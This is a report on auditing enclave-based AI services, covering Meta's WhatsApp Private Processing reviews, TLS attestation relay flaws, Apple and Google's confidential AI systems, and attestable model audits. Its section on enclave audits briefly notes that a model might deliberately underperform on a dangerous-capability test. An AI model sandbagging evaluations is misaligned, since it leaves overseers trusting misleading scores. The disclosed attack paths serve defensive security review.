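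4. This first VM, the orchestrator, passes the request to other VMs that run the models, after checking their evidence in the same way.
5. The answer returns encrypted, and the VMs keep no copy of the messages.

The phone also sends the current time and the minimum firmware versions it accepts. When the orchestrator checks the other VMs, it uses the stricter of the phone's values and its own, so an outdated policy on one side does not weaken the check.

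Some data leaves the enclave by design. If a question needs current information, the model writes a web search query, and the VM sends it unencrypted to Meta, which forwards it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, does not link queries to the user's identity, and lets users turn the feature off. Attestation cannot prevent a query from revealing something private, because the approved program itself sends the query.

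### What Trail of Bits found

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the system before launch. In February 2025, six consultants with access to the source code and to running machines tested the VMs with both genuine and modified hypervisors. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports finding no sign that Meta could see users' data during processing or kept it afterward. It also describes 28 issues, of which *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Trail of Bits, 2025) classes eight as high severity, four as medium, four as low and twelve as informational.

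Meta fully resolved 16 issues and partly resolved four. The eight that it left open are all of low or informational severity. The high-severity issues were:

| Problem | Status after the fixes |
|---|---|
| VMs loaded environment variables that no measurement covered | Resolved |
| Hypervisors could supply unmeasured hardware tables | Resolved |
| Phones accepted the firmware's own claim about its patch level | Resolved |
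| Attackers could reuse old evidence | Resolved |
| VMs did not check the GPU's evidence | Resolved |
| Phones accepted software listed only in a test log | Resolved |
| Phones accepted any AMD chip, not only Meta's | Partly resolved |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the VM images | Partly resolved |

#### Environment variables loaded after measurement

When a VM started, the host gave it a virtual disk with configuration files, certificates and log proofs. One file set environment variables, which are named settings that Linux passes to a program at startup. The variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load extra code before its own. AMD's launch measurement covered the VM's image but not this disk. An insider with access to the host could therefore have used `LD_PRELOAD` to load code that copied users' messages, and the evidence would still have matched the approved release.

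The VM now accepts only a fixed set of variables. Each value can be at most 50 characters long and can contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes, so it cannot hold a full file path.

Developers could make this mistake on any vendor's confidential VM, because the host can supply files to all of them. On Intel TDX, Meta could have recorded the file in a run-time register, but only if somebody had realized the file was dangerous. A common interface would have prevented the problem only if it had measured every input automatically or rejected unmeasured ones.

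#### Hardware tables left unmeasured

The hypervisor also gives each VM ACPI tables, which describe the virtual hardware. The tables can contain small programs that the VM's kernel runs while it sets up devices, and these programs can read and write memory. A malicious hypervisor could therefore describe a fake device whose setup program reads messages or encryption keys. AMD's memory encryption does not stop this, because the program runs inside the VM.

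Hess and colleagues demonstrated the method by adding a table for a fake device, which wrote a test value to a memory address they had chosen. The evidence did not change, because on SEV-SNP the tables were not in the memory that AMD measures at launch.

AMD recommended using a virtual TPM to measure such inputs. Meta instead adopted a bootloader based on Google's Oak project. The launch measurement now covers the expected hash of the tables, and the bootloader checks the hypervisor's tables against that hash.

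A platform difference contributed more to this attestation failure than to the other three described here. On TDX, the firmware can record the ACPI tables in run-time registers. Altered tables would then have changed the evidence, and a client that checked those registers would have refused to connect. Intel's developers had also written Linux code that lets a TDX VM accept only approved devices, and Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta use a similar list of approved devices. A common startup standard that measured the tables on every platform would have exposed the attack, but a common programming interface would not have, because the kernel processes the tables before the application starts.

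#### Patch levels taken from the firmware's own claim

WhatsApp's app compared the firmware version in AMD's attestation report with a required minimum. But the firmware writes that number itself, so compromised old firmware could report the latest version number instead of its own. The app never compared the reported version with the one in the signing key's certificate, which the firmware cannot forge.

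Hess and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this with an AMD chip whose old bootloader has a known flaw. The attacker would use the flaw to load malicious firmware, then use that firmware to sign a report containing Meta's genuine measurements, the latest version numbers and the attacker's own TLS key. The app now requires the version numbers in the certificate to meet its minimums.

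The developers had overlooked a rule specific to AMD. A common evidence format would not have helped, because it would have carried the same false number under a standard name. Shared verification code could have prevented the mistake if its AMD module included the comparison. This is a good reason for companies to use a maintained verifier instead of writing their own.

#### Evidence without freshness

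The VM put a hash of its TLS public key in the 64-byte field that AMD reserves for the program's own data. This tied the evidence to that key, but the VM did not include a nonce from the phone, so the same evidence and key worked for any number of connections.

An attacker who stole the private key from one VM could keep impersonating Private Processing from an ordinary server. Hess and colleagues imagine insiders who buy an AMD processor, run Meta's genuine VM image on it, and extract a key by tampering with the memory. The insiders then install a server in Meta's network that presents the stolen key and its evidence to phones, records the messages, and passes them on. Extracting the key is the difficult part, but they need to do it only once and can do it outside Meta's data centers, out of sight of its staff.

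Meta fixed this by creating new evidence for each connection and including in it the random value that the phone sends at the start of TLS. The phone rejects evidence with any other value.

Vendor differences did not cause this failure, because AMD, Intel and Arm attestation evidence can all include a nonce. A common protocol for attested TLS could have made the nonce mandatory, but the IETF had not finished one.

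#### Gaps that depended on AMD or NVIDIA

Meta's service needed hardware from both AMD and NVIDIA, which led to a missing GPU check. Its VMs switched the GPU to confidential mode but did not check its attestation evidence, so a malicious device could have posed as a protected H100 and recorded the data while AMD's evidence remained valid. The VM now checks the GPU against NVIDIA's reference values and shuts down if the check fails.

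The app also could not tell Meta's AMD chips from anyone else's. Researchers had extracted signing keys from some AMD processors and put them online, and AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips. An attacker could have used one of these keys to sign false evidence. Meta now publishes the identities of its machines in a log. Hess and colleagues consider this a partial fix because outsiders cannot confirm that the listed chips are sound.

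In another case, Meta could not enforce several AMD policy settings because KVM, Linux's hypervisor, did not yet support them. The policy lets a customer forbid risky hardware configurations, such as add-on memory devices that might help an attacker alter a VM's data. A company that compared only the chips' feature lists would have overestimated the protection available.

The reviewers also warned about side channels in the program that splits messages into tokens. The memory locations it reads depend on the text, and an AMD host can observe a VM's cache use in detail. The reviewers did not test whether someone could recover messages this way. They classed the issue as informational, and Meta has left it open.

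Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* concludes that none of the problems was a fundamental flaw in TEEs, but that other deployments are likely to repeat them. The conclusion about TEEs is well supported, because Meta could fix most of the problems in its own software. The prediction about other deployments is based on a review of one company's system, although later advisories for other products describe similar mistakes.

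### Why a nonce is not enough

Meta's nonce stops an attacker from replaying old evidence, but the attacker can still try to relay new evidence from another machine. Suppose a phone unknowingly connects to an attacker's server and sends a nonce. The attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine enclave, receives evidence containing it, and passes that evidence to the phone. The signature is valid and the nonce matches, but the phone is about to send its messages to the attacker.

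Including the TLS public key in the evidence makes this harder, because the server has to prove during the connection that it holds the matching private key. But an attacker who has obtained a copy of the private key can still complete the connection and present the enclave's evidence as its own.

To rule out both versions, the evidence has to depend on a secret that belongs to this one connection. The order of steps in TLS 1.3, the current version, makes that difficult:

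1. The client sends a random value and its half of a key exchange. The server replies with the other half, and both sides calculate a shared secret.
2. Both sides use the secret to derive keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, the opening exchange of messages.
3. The server sends its certificate and signs the handshake so far with the matching private key. In Meta's design, the certificate contains the attestation evidence.
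4. Both sides derive new keys for the application's data, such as prompts. These depend on the shared secret and on all the messages up to the end of the server's part of the handshake.

The server sends its evidence in step 3, before the keys that will protect the user's data are created in step 4, so the evidence cannot include anything derived from those keys.

### Seven methods, and none stops relaying

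Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. Each method puts a different value in the evidence:

| Value in the evidence | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS random value | Meta, according to the researchers' July 2026 slides |
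| A separate attestation nonce | No named product |
| A value that both sides derive from the client's first message | No named product |
| The server's public key | No named product |
| Attestation nonce and derived value | No named product |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a sample implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group, and Meta's updated design |
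| Attestation nonce, public key and derived value | An earlier IETF draft |

The property they tested can be written as follows:

`Client(ev, x) and Server(ev, y)  ⇒  x = y`

Here, `ev` is the evidence, `x` is the secret key the client holds, and `y` is the secret key held by the enclave that issued the evidence. If the property holds, a client that accepts the evidence always shares a key with that enclave. In a relay attack, `x` and `y` differ because the client shares its key with the attacker.

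Sardar and colleagues checked this property at three levels: the shared secret from step 1, the handshake keys from step 2 and the application keys from step 4. The third level is the strongest and implies the other two. All seven methods failed at that level. The researchers conclude that evidence sent during the handshake can reach the second level at best. The second level isn't enough, because the client uses its handshake key only to finish the handshake and encrypts its data with the application key.

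The result depends on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Relaying requires no stolen key if the evidence contains only the nonce, but the attacker needs the server's private key if the evidence also includes its public key. The model covers only connections in which the server proves its identity and the client does not, and it excludes connections that start from a key the two sides already share. The result still applies to a chat app that connects to an AI service in the usual way, because the model covers that kind of connection.

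The researchers' slides probably understate the protection in Meta's design. They list Meta as using only the nonce, but Hess and colleagues had found a hash of the public key in Meta's evidence even before Meta added the nonce. The researchers' later Internet-Draft groups Meta's updated design with those that use both. An attacker would therefore need a private key from one of Meta's VMs.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the affected services

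The analysis led to CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of it, lists one product, Cocos AI, which runs AI workloads in confidential VMs. Versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 are vulnerable to the same attack on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, so switching from one processor to the other would not have helped.

OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The score is based on a complex attack that requires local access but would seriously harm both confidentiality and integrity if it succeeded.

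Other projects responded over the summer. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, give this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 7, 2025 | The researchers report the flaw privately to the vendor |
| March 23, 2026 | Cocos AI publishes an advisory; the CVE follows three days later |
| July 22 | The Confidential Computing Consortium's sample implementation is archived |
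| July 23 | The writers of an IETF draft that places evidence in the handshake withdraw it |
| July 29 | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory on relay attacks against Contrast |
| September 3 | Privasys, another maker of enclave software, publishes advisories for several packages |
| September 4 | Privasys moves two of those packages to attestation after the handshake |

In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues say that Contrast and Meta's service are still vulnerable. Edgeless Systems has issued an advisory about its product, Contrast, but the claim about Meta is the researchers' own assessment of the protocol.

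#### Two bugs in vendor-specific code

Two later flaws in Cocos AI are more closely related to platform differences. In August, the project published an advisory for each, both with a severity of 9.1. The code that checks Intel TDX evidence could link it to the wrong session, and the code that checks AMD SEV-SNP evidence could accept a report whose 64-byte field was empty or missing.

Both checks were supposed to tie the evidence to the client's connection. The developers had to implement that rule separately for each vendor, and made a different mistake each time. A common interface could have helped by requiring an expected value for the field and rejecting evidence that didn't match it. TrustMee, the system that sends checking code along with the evidence, already passes the expected value to every vendor's checking program. But a bug in one of those programs could still cause it to skip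 the comparison.

#### How strong is the evidence?

The protocol analysis has passed peer review for ESORICS 2026, a European computer security conference, and its ProVerif models are public so others can repeat the work. The long list of advisories comes from an individual Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit one, and publication does not mean the IETF agrees with it.

The draft's list makes the problem look more widespread than it is. Three of its 14 entries record the same original flaw in Cocos AI, and seven concern packages from Privasys. Another entry, with the highest possible severity range, is about Contrast failing to detect some substituted container images, which is not a problem with binding evidence to TLS. The draft also predicts many more CVEs, with scores that the researchers call preliminary. The peer-reviewed result does not depend on any of these counts.

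### Is confidential computing itself broken?

Some news coverage treated the discovery as a problem with confidential computing in general. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that the attacks affected both Meta's service and Contrast.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the flaw is in a protocol, not in the hardware. Van Lare is an engineering executive at Anjuna, which sells the competing product Seaglass. He is right about where the flaw is, because the chip still protects the enclave's memory and its signature still describes the enclave correctly. But the user depends on the connection protocol as much as on the chip, because neither protection helps if the app has encrypted a message for the wrong server.

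Van Lare recommends checking an enclave before setting up any connection for user data, then giving it a secret that it uses to prove its identity on later connections. This can work well between a company's own servers. But somebody still has to deliver the secret safely, for example by encrypting it with a public key included in the evidence. An attacker who had stolen the matching private key could decrypt the secret and impersonate the enclave. The method therefore moves the binding problem to an earlier step, and a phone would have to rely on whoever distributed the secrets.

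#### Does the attacker need a stolen key?

A stronger objection is that the relay attack in the original Cocos AI advisory requires extracting the enclave's temporary TLS private key. An attacker who can do that may also be able to read the prompts in the enclave's memory, so the relay might gain them little.

Stealing an enclave's key gives an attacker more when the enclave uses that key for a long time. The attacker can then break in once and receive users' data on another server without keeping control of the enclave. In Meta's current design, the VM creates a new key pair for each connection request, and the evidence must contain a new nonce from the phone. An attacker therefore can't reuse a stolen key for later connections and would have to obtain each new key while the phone was still connecting, which is much harder.

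Sardar and colleagues answer that keys can leak without a break-in. Another system might create the key and send it to the enclave, leaving a copy outside. A faulty random number generator might also produce keys that an attacker can predict. They point to some AMD Zen 5 processors, on which an instruction for generating random numbers could report success while returning values that were not random enough. They do not show that this flaw exposed a key in any attested TLS product.

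The objection therefore implies that the risk is probably lower for services that create a new key inside the enclave for every connection. It does not justify the protocol's design, because a better protocol can detect the relay even when the attacker has the private key.

### Moving attestation after the handshake

The remedy is to send the evidence after the handshake finishes. By then, both sides have the application keys and can derive another value from the same connection secrets. The enclave hashes this value with the client's nonce and includes the result in its evidence. The client calculates the same hash and compares the two.

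An attacker in the middle would have one connection to the client and another to the enclave, each with different secrets. The approved software in the enclave includes only the value from its own connection, so the client would notice the mismatch, even if the attacker had stolen the server's TLS key. For this to work, the app must not send private data until the check has passed.

The review of WhatsApp shows that experts can easily miss this problem. In 2025, Hess and colleagues told Meta to add the phone's TLS random value to the evidence, and later marked the freshness issue as resolved. The change did prevent evidence from being replayed. In its later article, Trail of Bits goes further and recommends a value derived from the whole handshake, citing an IETF draft, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, that describes a way to do this.

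#### What Meta specifies now

In the design described in Meta's October 2026 white paper, the VM still sends the evidence in its certificate during the handshake. The evidence contains a hash of the VM's public key and a hash of a bundle that includes the phone's nonce. Neither hash depends on the application keys, so this is the kind of binding that failed in the formal analysis.

The white paper discusses an attacker who steals a certificate's private key and tricks phones into connecting to an unprotected server. Its stated defense is the nonce, which prevents the attacker from replaying earlier evidence. This defense does not cover an attacker who obtains a key in time to relay new evidence.

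The consequences could also last longer than one request. Meta now allows the attested connection to set up a shared secret, from which other protocols derive keys for chats and live audio or video. If a phone set up that secret with an attacker, the attacker could decrypt everything encrypted with those keys.

#### What the IETF has agreed on

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is addressing this problem, but its members have been considering competing designs. The July slides list three drafts that send evidence during the handshake and one that sends it afterward. One of the first three also allows new attestation later in the connection. Sardar and colleagues argue that if a service needs attestation after the handshake anyway, attestation during the handshake only adds complexity.

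*Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, June 2026 draft) sets out what a solution should achieve. The first goal is to bind attestation to the specific connection, and the draft cites CVE-2026-33697 as the reason. It also calls for fresh evidence, new checks during long connections, and attestation that supplements the server's ordinary proof of identity instead of replacing it. The draft leaves protocol design to other documents.

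Such a protocol can work across vendors because it can put the same hash in AMD's, Intel's or Arm's 64-byte field. Mihalcea and colleagues still require the two sides to negotiate an evidence format, because the vendors' formats differ.

Binding evidence to a connection also doesn't establish whose machine is at the other end. An attacker could run the approved software on their own genuine AMD server and redirect users to it. The enclave could then pass every check on its software and connection, even though the attacker physically controls the server. Sardar and colleagues call this a diversion attack. Mihalcea and colleagues therefore want the evidence to include an identifier that the infrastructure provider assigned to the machine.

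The client then needs a trustworthy list of the provider's machines, but AMD and Intel use different identifiers for their hardware. Participants in the IETF discussions have asked how a client should get the legitimate values. Meta's log of machine identities is one answer, but it covers only Meta's own AMD servers.

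## Can an outsider audit an enclave-based AI service?

An outsider can only partly audit an enclave-based AI service, because a valid attestation report identifies a program by its hash but does not show what the program does. To learn what the hash stands for, the auditor needs the source code, or at least the compiled program, and a build process that produces exactly that program from the source. The auditor also needs a public log that links each release to its measurements, and a way to inspect a real session.

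### From a hash to the code

Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different files, because build tools record details such as the time. The files' measurements then differ too, and an auditor cannot tell from them whether a timestamp or a backdoor caused the difference. A reproducible build removes such differences, so the auditor can compile the published source, calculate its measurement and compare it with the one in the evidence.

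Comparing rebuilt copies of a program won't reveal malicious code if everyone used the same compromised compiler, because the copies will all contain that code and still match, as *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) points out. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that reproducible builds bring users no benefit without independent verifiers, and that very few exist.

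WhatsApp's Private Processing shows how the chain works on AMD machines. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), which Meta updated in October 2026, each link vouches for the next:

1. AMD's launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, its command line and the initrd, a small set of files that Linux uses to start.
2. The initrd contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks it.
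3. Software in that file system checks each application container, model and system prompt against a hash that Cloudflare has signed.
4. The VM collects these signed hashes in a bundle and puts the bundle's hash in AMD's 64-byte field, so the phone can check everything at once.

Outsiders cannot fully verify that the compiled program matches its source code. Trail of Bits found that they could not reproduce the VM images and rated the problem high severity (finding TOB-WAPI-18). Meta has only partly fixed it. Meta has committed to releasing binaries to "eligible researchers", who can confirm that a binary matches the log but must work out what it does from the machine code.

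NCC Group, another security company that Meta hired, similarly concluded in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) that fully verifiable transparency would require open-source code and reproducible builds for every component. Until every component has both, users have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behavior in the closed parts.

An outsider also cannot fully audit the model, because Meta publishes hashes of its models and system prompts but keeps their contents private. An auditor can tell that the weights have changed, but not what the change does. When NCC Group reviewed the service, it generated summaries with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which anyone can download. An auditor could in principle have hashed the public files and looked for a match, but would have had to package them exactly as Meta did. A second model, which checked the summaries against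 Meta's standards, was private. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest depositing private components with a third party, so that someone could later prove what the enclave had run.

An auditor might receive a VM image only after Meta has stopped using it. Meta releases a new image every week, and each one expires within weeks. But Meta may hold back a binary, typically for up to 90 days, if it contains a security fix that a supplier has not yet announced.

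### What a transparency log adds

A transparency log is a public, append-only record of software releases that clients can use to check what a server runs. A company can still release a malicious build, but doing so leaves a permanent trace that researchers can find, which discourages the company from giving one user a special version.

Such logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. The operator then signs the root. To prove a release is in the log, the operator sends the client the neighboring hashes on the path to the root, about 20 for a log with a million entries. The client recalculates the root and compares it with the signed one. Altering an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept earlier roots could detect it. Auditors also have to compare roots with each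 other, in case the operator shows different people different logs.

Meta's log is simpler. Meta (2025) wrote in its launch announcement that phones check measurements against a "third-party ledger". According to a footnote in the later white paper, this ledger is a plain log that Cloudflare maintains, not a Merkle tree. Bakos Lang and colleagues had objected that Meta's documents used "inclusion proof" for what was really a signature.

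The phone can verify from the signature that Cloudflare approved a hash, but not that everyone else can see that hash. This matters if Cloudflare is dishonest or someone steals its signing key. Cloudflare numbers its signatures consecutively and anyone can fetch the latest entries, so an outsider who collected them all could spot a missing number. But Cloudflare could sign two hashes with the same number and publish only one. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so the main safeguard is the damage to Cloudflare's reputation if anyone found out.

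Old releases in the log also have to expire. NCC Group found that an attacker could have kept using any old VM image with known flaws, because phones did not check the signature's age. Phones now reject expired signatures and check a list of revoked releases that Meta publishes every three hours.

WhatsApp users can inspect a live session by turning on reports that record what the phone sent and received. Each report includes AMD's attestation report and certificates, Cloudflare's signature, and hashes of the other files that the VM loaded. If many users shared their reports, a researcher could check whether any of them had been sent to an unusual build. But the same closed-source app creates the reports and checks the evidence, so a full audit has to cover the app too.

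### How open are Apple, Meta and Google?

Apple gives outsiders the most material for an audit. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced the system, which runs on servers with Apple's own chips, in 2024. Apple publishes the binaries and offers a Virtual Research Environment, where researchers can run and modify the server software on a Mac. According to SecurityWeek, Apple also released source code for several components, including the ones that check attestation and filter logs, and offered rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws.

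The code Apple published for Private Cloud Compute (PCC) does not fully match what its servers do. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices that contacts PCC. That software used the published protocol, but the servers skipped some documented checks. A device sends a "one-time token" with each request, yet the researchers could use the same token two to five times. PCC also accepted a second, longer-lived token whose signature they had replaced with zeros, although Apple's source code contains a check for that signature.

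Tests by Dittmar and colleagues show why an auditor needs access to the live service, since source code can contain a check that the company has not switched on. They also found that Apple's builds are not reproducible and that the binaries lack symbols, the names that help a reader make sense of compiled code. They did not report a way to read other people's prompts, and they still needed a valid one-time token for every request.

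In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Attestation for components that could leak user data must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system, and Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google built an open-source host stack so that outsiders can inspect the software beneath the confidential VMs.

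When Apple announced the system, it promised to publish all binaries and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, and said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported that the updated security guide and research documentation would follow later in the year, and that the servers with Apple chips would keep running alongside the new ones.

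Google launched its own service, Private AI Compute, on its TPU chips in November 2025. In its technical description, Google said that an external auditor had validated the design and that further attestation and transparency features were on its roadmap. The auditor was again NCC Group, which examined the transparency log, the limits on outgoing data and the relay that hides users' internet addresses, among other parts, and noted several limitations in its coverage (NCC Group, 2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that NCC Group found a timing side channel in the relay that could reveal a user's identity under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users would obscure the signal.

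| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Meta Private Processing | Google Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips; since June 2026 also Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Titan chips | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 | Google TPUs |
| What outsiders get | Binaries, a security guide and some source code | White paper; binaries for eligible researchers | Technical description and a public review |
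| Log | Apple's append-only log | Hashes signed by Cloudflare | Google's log, which NCC Group reviewed |
| Research tools | Virtual Research Environment; live Google Cloud servers promised | Reports exported from the app | Left to the roadmap at launch |
| Outside reviews | Dittmar and colleagues, independent of Apple | NCC Group and Trail of Bits, hired by Meta | NCC Group, hired by Google |

Meta may be moving toward Apple's approach. Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, listed a Virtual Research Environment among the topics of a conference talk in June, but this is weak evidence that researchers can already use one.

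### How much of one audit carries over to the next?

Auditors can reuse their questions from one service to another much more easily than their tools. In any audit, they should ask which inputs are not measured, where readable data can leave the enclave, who can add entries to the log, and whether the operator can single out one user. NCC Group examined several of these points at both Meta and Google.

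Some technical knowledge also carries over from one service to the other. Apple and Meta both hide users' internet addresses with a protocol called Oblivious HTTP, so an auditor who has studied one relay will understand the other. But each company issues its own kind of anonymous credential, which the auditor has to test separately. Code that checks NVIDIA's GPU reports could work for both Meta's servers and Apple's new ones, with different reference values for the H100 and Blackwell. The processor checks differ because Meta uses AMD and Apple uses Intel on Google Cloud.

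An auditor can reuse very little of the remaining work on another service. Each company has its own software images, startup process and log, and Apple's research environment runs only Apple's software. Even within PCC, an auditor who has finished with the version on Apple chips has to repeat much of the work for the version on Google Cloud, where the root of trust, the host software and the GPU are all different. A standard evidence format would save the auditor from writing another parser, but that takes far less time than reading the code.

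NCC Group's review took 115 person-days and produced 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and left one open while development continued. The consultants mostly read source code, and the version they read could differ from the one Meta launched. Nobody could repeat a review of this size for each weekly release, so Bakos Lang and colleagues recommend a fixed procedure for recurring reviews of the private components.

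Reviewers can also disagree about the same flaw. NCC Group and Trail of Bits both found a flaw in how WhatsApp's app checked AMD's firmware version. Trail of Bits rated it high severity, while NCC Group rated none of its findings above medium. A customer who compares two services by counting severe findings could therefore be comparing the reviewers' rating scales. NCC Group also concluded that the evidence needed no further binding to the connection because of how Meta included the TLS key in it. Later research on relay attacks contradicts this conclusion.

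### What attestation cannot show

Attestation cannot show that a model is safe, accurate or fair, or that the program around it respects users' privacy. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the check that a client performs on a program *B* roughly like this:

`accept(B) = attestation of m(B) is valid  AND  m(B) is in the log`

Here, `m(B)` is the program's measurement. Nothing in the formula describes what *B* does with its input.

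They demonstrated the gap by simulating Apple Reference Image, a system that uses PCC to turn an iPhone's raw camera data into an authenticated photograph. The simulation ran on ordinary computers, with a software key in place of the secure hardware. One server processed each photograph and kept nothing, while the other did the same processing but also saved a gradient, the numbers that a neural network would use to learn from the image. Both servers passed every check and returned identical files for all 27 photographs.

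The saved gradient took up about 48 kilobytes, and the researchers could use it to reconstruct, almost without error, the 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph that the network had received. A color image of that size takes up the same space at 4 bytes per value, so the server had in effect kept a small copy of the photograph.

Husain and Nguyen stress that they have no evidence that Apple trains on these photographs. Their result also follows partly from the setup, because they approved both programs in advance and nobody was assigned to inspect them. An auditor with the second program's binary might have found the code that saved the gradient. They recommend restricting what an enclave can store and send out. Auditors can check these restrictions more easily than they can prove that a large program never learns from its input.

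Valid evidence from every server would not show whether a model is accurate or fair, so an auditor has to test the model itself. Apple offers no general way to send PCC a question, so Dittmar and colleagues had to disable a security feature on a Mac to run their tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored somewhat below Apple's published result. In tests of moral and racial bias, its answers differed from those of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini.

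### Running the audit inside an enclave

An enclave can help with such tests if the company will not share its model and the auditor will not share the test questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for this:

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, the enclave can first compress it and publish evidence that links the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
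2. The company and the auditor each check the enclave's evidence. The company then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and publishes the score in a transparency log, with signed evidence that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test.
4. When a user later sends a prompt, another enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the log. It returns the answer with evidence that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the score.

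The researchers built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with an unprotected CPU and an unprotected GPU, which ran the uncompressed model.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
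| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, but it doubled the price because Nitro required a larger rented machine. Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 2.2 times that of an unprotected processor. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Their summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure compares the unprotected processor with the GPU.

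That may be acceptable for a test that runs once per release, but 1.84 tokens per second is far too slow for a chatbot. The researchers expected GPUs with a confidential mode to cut the overhead to about five times. The later measurements on Blackwell suggest the overhead could be much lower.

Compression weakens the guarantee, because the evidence shows that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two would get the same score. Users also cannot see the private test, so they have to trust the auditor and the regulator who agreed on it. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge, and the enclave would then correctly certify a misleading score.

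Researchers have built a prototype that shows an outsider can verify a test result without seeing the model. They compare the openness of their test environment to that of Apple's PCC, which they say anyone can rebuild. Dittmar and colleagues' findings contradict that claim about PCC.

### TRACE and the Weight Custody Manifest

Two new formats could make audit records more portable, but both are at an early stage. On August 25, 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that it would host TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a specification from the confidential computing company OPAQUE. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop it.

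A TRACE record binds the hardware environment, the software, the policies in force, the data's classification and the tools an AI agent used. It builds on existing standards, including EAT and EAR. An auditor could then read records from different clouds with the same program, but the verifier underneath would still need separate code for each vendor. A record can show which policy applied without showing that the policy was adequate or that the software enforced it correctly.

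TRACE is a specification with influential supporters, but services do not use it yet. Meta's October 2026 white paper, for example, describes Meta's own attestation bundle and Cloudflare's signatures.

OPAQUE's second format, the Weight Custody Manifest, lets an AI company set conditions for decrypting its weights on a customer's machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the September release as a preview for developers. A key server releases the decryption key only after checking the enclave's evidence, which can include evidence from the GPU. Existing services already work this way, but the manifest adds a common format for the conditions.

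OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs the key server and the protected program in a single ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the protocol's logic works as written, but a developer still has to test it on the machines that will hold the weights.

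Even on real hardware, the key server cannot distinguish a valid signature made by a genuine chip from one made by an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. OPAQUE acknowledges this limit and refers users to published research on physical attacks.

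## Would one common design be safer than several?

One common hardware design would probably not make enclaves safer, because all chips would share the same protections for memory and keys, along with any flaws in them. A common interface probably would make enclaves safer. Programs would start enclaves and check their attestation evidence the same way everywhere, while each chip maker would still decide how to protect memory and keys.

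### The case for uniformity

A single design would let security reviewers concentrate on one target. Cyberus Technology's *Confidential Computing in 2026* (2026) reports 58 cataloged vulnerabilities in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP up to mid-2024. In 81% of them, the host could attack the confidential VM. The report links 53% to firmware and 38% to improper input checks. Intel and AMD write their firmware separately, so a thorough review of one company's code does not improve the other's.

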